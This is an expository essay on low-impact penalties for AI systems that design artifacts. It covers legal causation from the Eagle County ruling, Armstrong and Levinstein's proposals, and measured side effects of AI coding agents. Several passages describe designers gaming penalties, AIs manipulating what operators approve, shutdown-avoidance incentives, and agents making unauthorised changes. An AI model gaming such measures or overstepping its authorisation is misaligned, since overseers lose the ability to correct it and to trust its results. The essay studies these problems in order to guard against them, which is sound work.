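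The railway case shows that choosing a baseline doesn't settle which effects count. Seven Utah counties and a railway company wanted to build an 88-mile line to carry waxy crude oil out of the Uinta Basin towards Gulf Coast refineries. Nobody disputed that the line's purpose was to increase oil production. Without it, there would be fewer wells, so a simple comparison with that baseline would count the extra drilling as an effect of the railway.

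The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, published an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages, including supporting documents. The Board estimated how many wells the railway would lead to and some of the emissions from refining, but didn't examine the effects of drilling and refining in detail. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups challenged the approval. In August 2023 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, largely agreed with them on this point. It said the effects were foreseeable and the Board had to consider them because it could refuse the railway if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits.

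The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 0 on May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the majority held that an agency doesn't have to review an effect merely because it is foreseeable and wouldn't happen without the project. Oil wells and refineries are separate projects. Other companies would decide whether to build them, and the Board doesn't regulate them.

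Distance alone isn't enough to exclude an effect. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, point out that the Court still accepted that a review may cover run-off that harms fish many miles down a river, or emissions that drift downwind. But a separate project can break the legal chain of causation. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on which effects to study, and agencies may still study more than the minimum.

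Three of the eight justices reached the same result on narrower grounds. Justice Sotomayor argued that an agency need not study an effect if the law doesn't allow the agency to change or reject the project because of it. Railways have to carry whatever lawful freight customers bring, so in her view the Board couldn't have rejected this railway because of the oil.

The majority was also concerned about the burden of reviews that try to cover everything. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that strict courts had slowed or blocked many projects and led agencies to prepare ever longer statements. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, replies that the Court cited no evidence for these claims. It argues that disclosure does good even though NEPA doesn't require agencies to choose the least harmful option,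 because agencies regularly change their plans to reduce harms they discover. It also finds the ruling unclear on whether separate projects are always outside a review or only when an agency excludes them.

Kranz and Perls warn that an agency could divide one project into several smaller ones whose effects each look minor. They also say the Court assumed that other agencies would review the drilling and refining. It didn't consider that more projects are likely to escape review if Congress or the agencies narrow the law's reach, which could leave the wells' effects out of every statement.

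### Who may cut the chain?

Suppose a public agency were deciding whether to approve the weaker additive, knowing that farmers would respond by using more fertiliser. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the agency would have to count the extra algae, because the response is foreseeable and the agency could refuse approval. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, it could probably leave out the farmers' response, because farmers make their own decisions, but it would still have to consider a residue that kills fish downstream. Under Justice Sotomayor's test, the answer would depend on whether the agency could lawfully refuse an additive because of what farmers do. All three approaches could use the same no-action baseline and the same forecast.

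The argument that somebody else will review the later decision is reasonable when true, but it is much weaker for ethanol, because no US agency reviews a Brazilian farmer's decision to clear a forest. An artifact penalty could likewise leave out a human-mediated effect only if a named body will examine the effect and has the power to stop it. In the reservoir example, that body would be a regulator who can limit fertiliser, but the town has just lifted its limit.

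Courts can defer to the Surface Transportation Board partly because the Board isn't the company building the railway. A designer that chose where to end its own analysis could lower its penalty by stopping just before the harm. In these cases Congress, public agencies and judges chose what to count, and better forecasts could not have made that choice for them. For example, measuring how much land farmers cleared doesn't establish whether a fuel producer should be charged for the clearing.

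Even when everyone agrees to count an effect, a small change in its estimated size can decide whether a product passes a threshold. Ethanol met EPA's condition by 1.3 grams, while estimates of its land-use emissions ranged from 7.4 to 104 grams. Reports of an artifact's penalty should therefore include results under several models of users, to show whether approval depends on one disputed response. Some designs avoid most of the dispute. Searchinger and colleagues favoured fuel made from municipal and crop waste, because nobody has to clear land to replace the waste.

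## How can a design meant to change the world pass a low-impact test?

A cancer cure or a cheap power source is meant to have a large effect, and an impact penalty counts that effect against the design. This conflict hardly arises in the strawberry problem, which Naiff and Goel take from Yudkowsky and in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The task takes extraordinary ability, but the intended effect is limited to the strawberries on the plate. A cancer cure has much wider effects even if everything goes well. The examples on Arbital are that patients notice they are healthy, hospitals lose income and the world's population rises.

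Armstrong and Levinstein saw the difficulty in 2015. They reasoned that people can't list every harm they want to avoid but can usually describe the benefit they want, so one could penalize impact in general but exempt that benefit.

### Lowering the penalty weight

The simplest approach is to make no exception and lower λ until the AI produces something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that a single reduction might skip the safe range. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) gives a condition under which careful tuning avoids this.

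His condition requires a task score from 0 to 1. Suppose acceptable designs have an impact of at most 1, catastrophic ones have an impact of at least 10, and the best acceptable design scores 0.3 more on the task than the worst acceptable one. A catastrophic design scores at most 1 and loses at least 10λ to the impact penalty, so it can't beat doing nothing while λ is above 0.1. Once λ falls to 0.3, the best acceptable design loses at most 0.3. It then does at least as well as any design below the acceptable standard, so the AI produces something useful. The safe range therefore runs from 0.3 down to 0.1.

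Halving λ at each step can't skip a range whose top is three times its bottom, but subtracting a fixed amount can, as Lindner and colleagues warn. For example, starting at 1.1 and subtracting 0.35 each time would take λ straight from 0.4 to 0.05. The starting value matters too, because a λ of 1 may already be far too low for the units in which the penalty measures impact. TurnTrout suggests setting the scale by a tiny impact, such as that of making one paperclip. At the first λ, the penalty for one paperclip would then equal the value of the whole task.

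A low-impact test works only if catastrophes have much more impact than acceptable designs. That is plausible when the task is to fetch an object, but less so when it is to design a power source. Suppose a good reactor has a task score of 1 and an impact of 100, because it changes so much of the economy. Suppose a faulty reactor has a task score of 0.8, and its impact is only 20 because few people buy it and it poisons one river.

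| Penalty weight λ | What the AI offers |
|---|---|
| Above 0.04 | Nothing |
| Between 0.04 and 0.0025 | The faulty reactor |
| Below 0.0025 | The good reactor |

Lowering λ in smaller steps doesn't help here, because the faulty reactor still comes first. Gradually raising a fixed limit on impact, which a reader of TurnTrout's post preferred to a penalty, would also allow the faulty reactor, with an impact of 20, before the good one, with an impact of 100.

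Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper objection is that a safe range may not exist. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something, which might then affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. If the news that an AI has designed a cure adds 50 to the impact of every design, the impacts of 1 and 10 in TurnTrout's example become 51 and 60. The ratio falls from 10 to about 1.2, but with those task scores his condition needs a ratio above 3.3.

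Tuning λ is less dangerous for a designer than for an agent in one respect. If λ is too low, the designer produces a document, which people can read before they build anything. The added safety depends on whether readers can recognise a dangerous design on paper.

### Leaving the design out of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein's next proposal was to exclude the AI's output from the penalty. Their formula extends the one they used for coarse variables:

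$$R=\max_{w}\,\bigl|P(V_w\mid X,O)-P(V_w\mid \neg X,O)\bigr|$$

*O* is the message the AI sends, and *X* still means that the AI was switched on. Both probabilities now assume that the same message goes out. Armstrong and Levinstein make this possible without the AI by adding a second system that sends a random message whenever the AI is off.

The formula therefore compares the real world with one in which random characters happened to spell out the AI's message. For a recipe of 2,000 characters drawn from 30 symbols, the odds of that are about 1 in 10²⁹⁵⁴. The calculation still works, because a conditional probability takes the condition as given.

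Whatever people do with the message happens in both worlds, so it cancels out. If the AI also copies itself to another computer, that happens in only one world, so it raises the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein propose the formula to block the AI's other routes of influence and confine the risk to the message. They state that it does not make the message itself safe.

The message a designer sends is its design, and a randomly generated copy of that design would have the same effects. The formula therefore gives a score of 0 to both the short-lived additive and the self-renewing one, and it would give the same score to an additive that poisoned the whole town. It may still be worth using on a designer with internet access, but it doesn't help in choosing between two designs.

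Another option is to leave the message in the penalty and replace the random generator with something that writes sensible messages, such as a person or a chatbot. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI would then have a reason to imitate its stand-in perfectly. If the stand-in were a water chemist, the AI would write the chemist's recipe, which the company could have got by asking the chemist. They therefore looked for something other than the message to hold fixed.

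### Conditioning on success

Suppose an AI's owners want it to make them rich with stock market advice. They decide to announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. Armstrong and Levinstein call this announcement *A* and put it into the formula in place of *O*. The AI now has to make two worlds alike. In one, it gave the advice and the announcement followed. In the other, a random tip led to the same announcement.

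Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a version with definite odds. The AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and *A* is the event that this stock beats all the others. A random pick succeeds one time in 1,000. The AI can raise that chance as far as its skill allows without penalty, because the formula compares only worlds in which the pick succeeded. They call the AI in this role a "probability pump", which makes a possible outcome more likely.

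This could suit some artifacts. The water company could list 1,000 recipes made from approved ingredients and announce success if the reservoir is clear in August. Suppose ten of the recipes work, and one of those ten also kills the snails. Without the AI, a recipe that succeeds by luck then kills the snails 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one fact, the variant used earlier in the weather example. The table gives the penalty for each choice, first with these numbers and then for a case where nine of the ten working recipes kill the snails.

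| Working recipes that kill snails | AI picks one that kills them | AI picks one that spares them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first row shows the penalties the company would want. The clear water adds nothing to the penalty, while killing the snails adds a lot. In the second row, the AI gets the larger penalty for finding the one clean recipe, because most lucky successes would have killed the snails.

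The method also requires that success could plausibly have happened without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein want the chance of *A* without the AI not to be too low, so that the comparison world is fairly ordinary. They condition on the announcement because it is easier to define than real success, and they argue that it is a good enough sign of success in a world without the AI.

A cancer cure fails both requirements. Suppose a random recipe cures cancer one time in a billion, while error or fraud produces a false announcement one time in 10,000. Without the AI, 99.999 per cent of announcements would then be false, so the AI has to imitate a world in which the trial results look good but patients keep dying. With the same rate of false announcements, only about 9 per cent of the stock market successes would be false. Conditioning on success therefore works best for designs that people had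 a fair chance of finding by luck, which are the ones they least need an AI to find.

### Half a recipe each

Armstrong and Levinstein's fourth approach divides the work between two AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI won't aim the laser, because saving the planet is a very large impact. So one AI, Alice, supplies the x-coordinate, and another, Bob, supplies the y-coordinate. Each AI's score covers only worlds in which the other is switched off.

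With Bob off, the laser will miss no matter what Alice does. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore has almost no impact, and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate, and the laser hits. Alice would still get a penalty for escaping or for hiding something dangerous in her output, since either would change the world even with Bob off.

The arrangement breaks down if the AIs can observe each other. Two robots that met would each have to assume that the other was inactive while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. Alice also plans as if the asteroid will hit, so her penalty may not count harms that would appear only after the collision, even though people will be alive to suffer them if the laser works.

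The equivalent for the reservoir would be an additive in two parts, one designed by Alice and the other by Bob, that affects the water only when the parts are mixed. Neither part does anything by itself, so both AIs would receive a penalty of zero, even if the mixture killed every fish. The laser avoids this problem because people already know what a hit will do, and a single coordinate leaves little room for any other effect. With a new substance, people most need to check how the mixture behaves, and neither penalty includes that.

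Armstrong later found another flaw. Alice could reach her goal by building a robot that gives the correct coordinate if Bob is off and does something different if Bob is on. Alice is scored only on the first case, but the second is what will happen. The 2015 paper contains the same problem in its simplest form. A rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off, but a nuclear war starts if it is on, counts as low impact. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to exclude such artificial either-or rules but found no easy way to distinguish them from natural ones.

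One possible fix is to accept Alice's output only if a very capable observer couldn't tell from it that Bob's state mattered. A correct x-coordinate would pass because it is the same number whether Bob is on or off. Half of a two-part additive would always fail because it is designed to behave differently when the other half is present.

Two AIs can also have a large impact that neither counts, even if nobody split the task on purpose. Arbital describes two AIs that share a job, each ready to do all of it if the other stops. Each AI compares acting with doing nothing, predicts that the other would have done the work anyway, and calculates an impact of almost zero. If the water company sent the same request to two AIs as a precaution, both could recommend the self-renewing additive without a penalty. The company would have to score both recipes together, as with copies of one artifact.

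### Who draws the causal graph?

Lindner and colleagues suggest sorting effects by their causes. If a task has a definite goal state, a causal graph (a diagram of causes like the earlier one for the farmers' runoff) shows which effects follow from that state. The AI should leave these consequences of the task alone, but it may undo its other effects. Lindner and colleagues wanted to stop an agent from reversing its own success, but the same graph could also show which effects to exempt from the penalty.

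For the reservoir, part of the graph might look like this:

```
                       +--> clear water --> swimmers, hungry fish
                       |
recipe --> additive ---+
                       |
                       +--> poisoned snails
```

If the goal is clear water, the swimmers are exempt and the snails count, which seems right. But some fish fed on the algae and now starve. Their deaths are also exempt because they follow from the clear water, while the same number of deaths by poisoning would count. If the goal is instead described as a treated reservoir, which is one step earlier, every effect in the diagram follows from it and the penalty falls to zero, even though the additive is the same.

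Arbital raises this problem with an AI that has to paint all cars pink. People will notice that their cars have changed colour, and the penalty shouldn't count that. But the paint might consist of tiny machines that keep copying themselves, and the copying is also a consequence of painting the cars. A cancer cure might likewise replicate until it consumed the biosphere. The obvious difference is that people are happy with some consequences and not with others. Arbital objects that this is a value judgement, and researchers turned to measuring impact to avoid such judgements.

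Arbital then considers exempting only the consequences that usually follow from completing a task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, while very few lead to self-copying machines. The test fails for an AI that has to shut down a nuclear power plant. Its operators want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, but under this test it would aim for the usual amount. Conditioning on success similarly accepted the usual harm when most working recipes killed the snails. Counting only releases above the usual amount would solve the problem for radioactivity, but somebody has to know which changes are harmful, such as more radioactivity or fewer snails.

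Other tasks have no goal state. A power source is scored every day it runs, perhaps for 40 years, so there is no single point in the graph after which everything is a consequence of success. Lindner and colleagues leave such tasks as an open problem.

The designer shouldn't draw the graph, for the same reason it shouldn't choose where to end its own analysis. But whoever draws it needs to know how the artifact works, and if the additive is a new substance, the AI that designed it may be the only source of that knowledge. People could fix the goal in advance as "clear water" and have a second system fill in the arrows, but a mistake about which arrow leads to the fish would still determine whether the fish deaths count.

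If no general rule can separate good consequences from bad ones, Arbital falls back on asking people. The impact measure would sort a plan's predicted effects by size, and the operators would decide about the large ones. For a cancer cure, they might approve healthier patients and a larger population, and the AI would then minimise all other effects. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the AI should ask for feedback. This suits an AI that produces designs, because it can ask before anything happens. Arbital warns, however, that an AI may look for effects that its operators will approve by mistake, or try to influence what they approve.

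### A cure that kills on schedule

The penalty can also encourage a designer to build an artifact that undoes its own benefit. Suppose 1,000 patients will each die of cancer in two years. An ordinary cure would give each of them 20 more years. A second cure removes the tumours equally well, then kills each patient on the day the cancer would have.

If the task score counts tumours removed, both cures get the full score. The ordinary cure adds 20,000 years of life, along with everything the patients do in that time. After the lethal cure, the world returns to the baseline as each patient dies. If the penalty counts these differences from the baseline, any λ above zero favours the lethal cure. The stepwise baseline doesn't help, because a designer chooses an effect and its reversal in the same act.

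A measure that counts only people's losses removes this incentive. Neither cure leaves the patients with fewer options than they would have had with cancer, so both score zero. The task score then has to break the tie. Vika's remedy of rewarding every state in which the task remains done would break it by giving points for each year a patient lives.

Lindner and colleagues object that this remedy gives an agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, and that a reward large enough to prevent the AI from undoing its work may also outweigh the penalty for the work's side effects. At one point per year, the ordinary cure earns 20,000 points more than the lethal one. If ruining a river carried a penalty of 5,000 points, a version of the cure whose manufacture ruined one would still be worthwhile.

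Arbital's example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills other people to keep the death rate constant is different, because it restores the baseline death rate without returning anyone to the position they would have been in. John, Askell and Wilkinson draw a similar distinction in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, where they argue that standard offsets neither reverse the harms of the original emissions nor benefit the same group of people.

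An artifact could also avoid a penalty on a total by offsetting one change with another. Suppose an additive kills 10,000 fish in a reservoir, and its instructions tell the company to release 10,000 fish into a lake. A penalty based on the total number of fish would be zero. Measuring the reservoir and the lake separately would count both changes. A measure of losses would count the dead fish however many were released into the lake.

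Undoing an effect is sometimes welcome, as when an agent that has opened the front door to go shopping shuts it on the way out. Vika argues that whether it is welcome depends on whether the effect was part of the objective. Lindner and colleagues describe this as a distinction between means and consequences. An open door is a means of getting to the shop, while an intact vase is a consequence of rescuing it.

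Dissolving stitches are designed to hold a wound together until it heals and then disappear when they are no longer needed. With stitches that dissolved on the second day, the wound would reopen. Yet a measure based only on how soon the body returned to its state without stitches would favour the ones that dissolved too early.

The short-lived additive combines both kinds of undoing. When it breaks down after a season, a foreign chemical leaves the water, which is like shutting the door. The algae also come back, which undoes the purpose of the treatment. The additive has succeeded if the company asked for one clear summer, but failed if it asked for a permanently clear reservoir. The deviation from the baseline is the same in both cases, so the company has to state in its request how long the effect should last.

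### Five million tonnes of nothing

Even with a precise request, the size of a change doesn't show whether it does harm. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, a penalty on the mass of waste favoured a little toxic waste over a lot of harmless oxygen. They also describe the opposite case, in which the AI discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work. People would want this, but an impact penalty would discourage it.

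A power source's large effect on the world may be the reason to build it. Suppose a new reactor replaces several coal plants, keeps 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year out of the air, and produces 20 tonnes of radioactive waste. Measured by mass, it departs from the baseline by 5,000,020 tonnes. The designer could reduce that number by 20 by eliminating the waste, or by 21 by making the reactor very slightly less productive, so that a coal plant burned enough extra fuel to emit 21 more tonnes of carbon dioxide.

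Lowering λ wouldn't change which of the two reduces the penalty more. The measure needs to weight each substance by how much harm a tonne of it does. Lindner and colleagues note that AUP allows this, because people can choose value functions that treat good and bad effects differently. They regard choosing those functions well as an open problem.

Imperfect weights can still improve on mass as a measure of impact. If avoided carbon dioxide has a weight of zero, the reactor's penalty depends only on the 20 tonnes of waste, so the designer can reduce the penalty only by dealing with the waste. A negative weight would be riskier because, like the negative penalties discussed earlier, it would give the designer credit to offset other harms.

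## What has been measured on software written by AI systems?

For a reactor or a water additive, somebody has to forecast the world both with and without the artifact. Software is easier to test because the earlier version still exists, so a tester can repeatedly run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. In a sealed test environment, the code also doesn't change unless somebody edits it, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same.

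### Tests that must keep passing

SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems released in 2023, contains a comparison of this sort. Each problem comes from a resolved bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI gets the report and the code from before the developers' fix, and writes a patch (a change to that code). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the patch must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and has to pass on the new code, which shows that the patch does its job. The other set passes on the old code and has to keep passing.

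The tests that have to keep passing amount to a list of things to preserve. They can be written in the same form as relative reachability, with tests in place of states:

$$d=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max\{0,\;T_i(\text{old})-T_i(\text{new})\}$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if a program passes test *i* and 0 if it fails, and *M* is the number of tests. This reading is an inference. SWE-bench has no penalty weight λ, because a patch that fails even one test gets no credit. A patch that broke 2 of 400 tests would have a deviation of only 0.005. Under an ordinary penalty, the patch could be useful enough to outweigh that deviation, but under SWE-bench's rule it would still get no credit.

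The list also leaves out whatever the task is supposed to change, since it includes only tests that passed both before and after the developers' own fix. But this also removes tests for anything the developers broke by accident, so an AI can break the same things without failing a test on the list. The list also covers only what somebody thought to test, so a new program for the reservoir's dosing pump could pass every test of the valve and still kill the fish.

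### When the tests are wrong

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the 138. That share can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. But the audit found about 82 faulty problems, so at least 16 per cent of the 500 are faulty.

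The tests were too narrow in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a patch that does the same job under another name fails. The tests were too wide in 18.8 per cent. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

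Both examples concern tests of new behaviour, but similar faults could distort a list of things to preserve and lead to good work being rejected. A test that is too narrow would protect a detail nobody needs and favour the design most like the developers' own. If the test is too wide, it would penalise a design for not preserving something nobody had asked to keep. The audit covered only problems that the model often failed, so it wasn't a search for patches that pass every test but break something no test covers, which is the more dangerous error for an impact check.

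OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Pro, like Verified, requires a patch to pass new tests without breaking existing functions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation after judging roughly 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks flawed.

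### Building on the agent's own code

SWE-bench checks a patch once, right after the AI writes it, but an artifact's later effects include those on the next person who has to change it. *SWE-CI* (2026) distinguishes such snapshot tests from tests in which each change becomes the starting point for the next, so that the consequences of early decisions can appear.

The cleanest comparison is in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, the same agent attempted the same task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Five coding systems, each with two language models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. The table shows how often the agent completed the new task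 with all tests from earlier tasks also passing.

| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Starting from developers' code | Starting from its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Some of the gap in the middle row follows from the definition, because an inherited failure counts against the agent unless the agent repairs it. But the agents also solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often on those pairs. When the inherited code passed its tests, Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage. In 28 per cent of the cases with an inherited failure, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the missing function had never existed and the failure was not damage.

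This design comes close to measuring what Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks bonus was meant to capture, which is how well somebody could carry out a later task in the same place. However, its baseline contains an ordinary designer's answer instead of no change. It also measures how well a coding agent does the later task, and people might find the same code harder or easier to work with.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on longer sequences, using 280 chains of 20 successive requests built from 140 Python projects. Each request opened a new conversation on the code the previous one had left, and nobody told the agent whether its earlier work had passed. On average, the agents finished 51 per cent of the chains with every hidden test passing. Depending on the model, agents broke a previously passing test in 23 to 43 per cent of attempts.

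Only 39 per cent of chains had no missed request or broken test at any point. Another 12 per cent went wrong but were right again by the last request. A check of the final code alone counts these chains as fully correct, just as a single late check of the reservoir can miss that fish died if the population has since recovered. Missing such temporary failures may be acceptable if nobody used the program in the meantime.

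Like Pan and colleagues, Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' code that had passed its tests was nearly as good to build on as the developers' code. The problems came from mistakes that went unnoticed. When a model had to judge whether a finished implementation was correct, it was right 53 per cent of the time, so a penalty based on such a model's opinion of a design would be little better than a guess. When an outside check told agents that verification had failed and they had one chance to repair the work, the average completion rate rose to 59 per cent. The share of chains with a broken test also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, presumably because a repair is one more change that can break something.

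### After people accept the code

Benchmarks can't show what happens in projects that people depend on. In these projects, contributors propose changes as pull requests, which maintainers may review before merging them into the shared code. Four studies from 2026 compare what happened to merged changes by AI agents and by people.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 pull requests until somebody changed or deleted them. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) also followed individual lines, in 182 projects, and sorted the later changes by purpose. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts, which undo a merged change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one, and used human reviewers and a language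 model to confirm each match.

| Study | Time followed | Event counted | Agents' code compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | At least 5 months | Any change to a line | 17% lower rate if each pull request counts equally; no significant difference if each line does |
| Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | Any change to a line | 11% higher rate, not significant |
| Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | Corrective change to a line | 49% higher rate |
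| Kraishan | 90 days | Revert | Codex 6.1%, Devin 14.5%, people 11.5% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | Confirmed follow-up fix | 3.68% against 2.34% |

A changed line is poor evidence of harm, since people also edit code to extend it. Corrective changes are better evidence, and both studies that isolate faults find more of them in agents' code. The absolute difference is small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of people's. A revert is the closest to a judgement that a change should never have been made, but the evidence on reverts is weak. Xia and Miller's estimate ranges from 43 per cent below the human rate to 254 per cent above it. Kraishan detected reverts from the messages attached to later edits of each pull request's most-changed file, which misses any revert not described as one. Developers also choose which agent gets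 which task, so Codex's low rate may partly reflect easier work.

The choice of unit can by itself determine how much AI-written code people appear to have changed. Rahman and colleagues imagine 100 pull requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines that somebody soon reformats, while the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody touches. People then changed 91 per cent of the lines but only 1 per cent of the pull requests. The self-renewing additive's penalty likewise changed when its states were divided more finely.

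*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then reported 88 versions of the analysis on one set of code. For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects showed that people changed its code sooner than human code. Those versions treated every line as independent evidence. When the researchers accounted for the fact that one edit often changes many lines in the same project, the number fell to 3, no more than chance would produce. For agents that work under closer supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of analysis changed the size of the difference but hardly ever its direction.

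Who makes the repairs also matters, because people who need the original designer to fix an artifact can't really correct it on their own. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that did the original work also opened 69.6 per cent of the confirmed fixes to agents' work. In Xia and Miller's data, people made more than half of the bug-fixing changes to agents' lines. The two studies count different things, but both suggest that agents do much of the upkeep on their own code, and an inaction rollout would leave that upkeep out.

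All four studies examine what happened to the code. None of them measures what the code did to the people who used the programs.

### Changes nobody authorised

Tests that must keep passing protect a list of things and leave everything else open. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) turns this around by listing what an agent may change and counting any other change as a side effect. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If a user asks for a reply to a customer, for instance, the agent may send the reply but not add a comment to a related internal ticket. In symbols, the side effects are

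$$W\setminus(A_{\text{explicit}}\cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

where *W* is the set of changes the agent made, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is the set the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ allows for a little routine bookkeeping.

Across 11 models, 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of runs that met the user's goal included an unauthorised change. The second figure includes runs from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask before doing anything. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as successful even when the agent guesses and acts. Without them, the rate among successful runs is 4.1 per cent, which still shows that finishing a task and leaving other things alone are separate skills. Qwen 3.5 Plus met the goal in 90.5 per cent of runs and made unauthorised changes in 25.9 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro met the goal in 85.6 per cent and made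 unauthorised changes in 5.5 per cent.

SABench scores the agent's own actions, not what its products do later. Forwarding the wrong email counts as one violation whatever the recipient does with it. A designer that hands over the requested recipe makes only one change, which the company authorised, so both reservoir additives would score zero. Of the impact penalties discussed so far, researchers have tried only Overman and Bayati's version of AUP on code changes.

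### What a reservoir doesn't allow

Cuadron and Gupta ran each of their 280 chains eight times with each of ten models, for a total of 22,400 attempts. Every attempt at a chain began from the same code, with the same versions of the supporting software. A town can't repeat a summer under the same conditions, because the weather, fish and farmers will be different next year. The company could test an additive repeatedly in tanks, but tanks don't reproduce the river, and a prediction about the river would still rest on a model that may omit something important.

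Software is also easy to revert. Projects keep every earlier version of their code, so maintainers can restore last week's program exactly. Restoring the code doesn't undo what the faulty version did, such as deleting customers' records or sending out wrong bills, although a backup may help with the records. Reverting a physical artifact would mean collecting every copy and everything it has released, which is possible for a pump, slow for the short-lived additive, and impossible for the self-renewing one.

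Finally, most faults in code show up quickly. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted within 30 days came in the first week. But a 90-day study would not detect harm from a residue that takes 30 years to reach the fish.

Research on physical products is at a much earlier stage. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, discuss AI systems that design machines and devices, and believe theirs is the first assessment of those risks. They warn that a system that takes too little account of a product's surroundings may design something harmful. They also point out that faster design could shorten product cycles and so increase consumption, an effect that a test of any single product would miss. Their article is a perspective, not an experiment, and sets out principles such as human oversight and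 accountability. The experiments with relative reachability and AUP described so far took place in grid worlds and games, and none scored a physical design, so they can't show whether either measure would rank two real additives in the order the invented numbers suggest.
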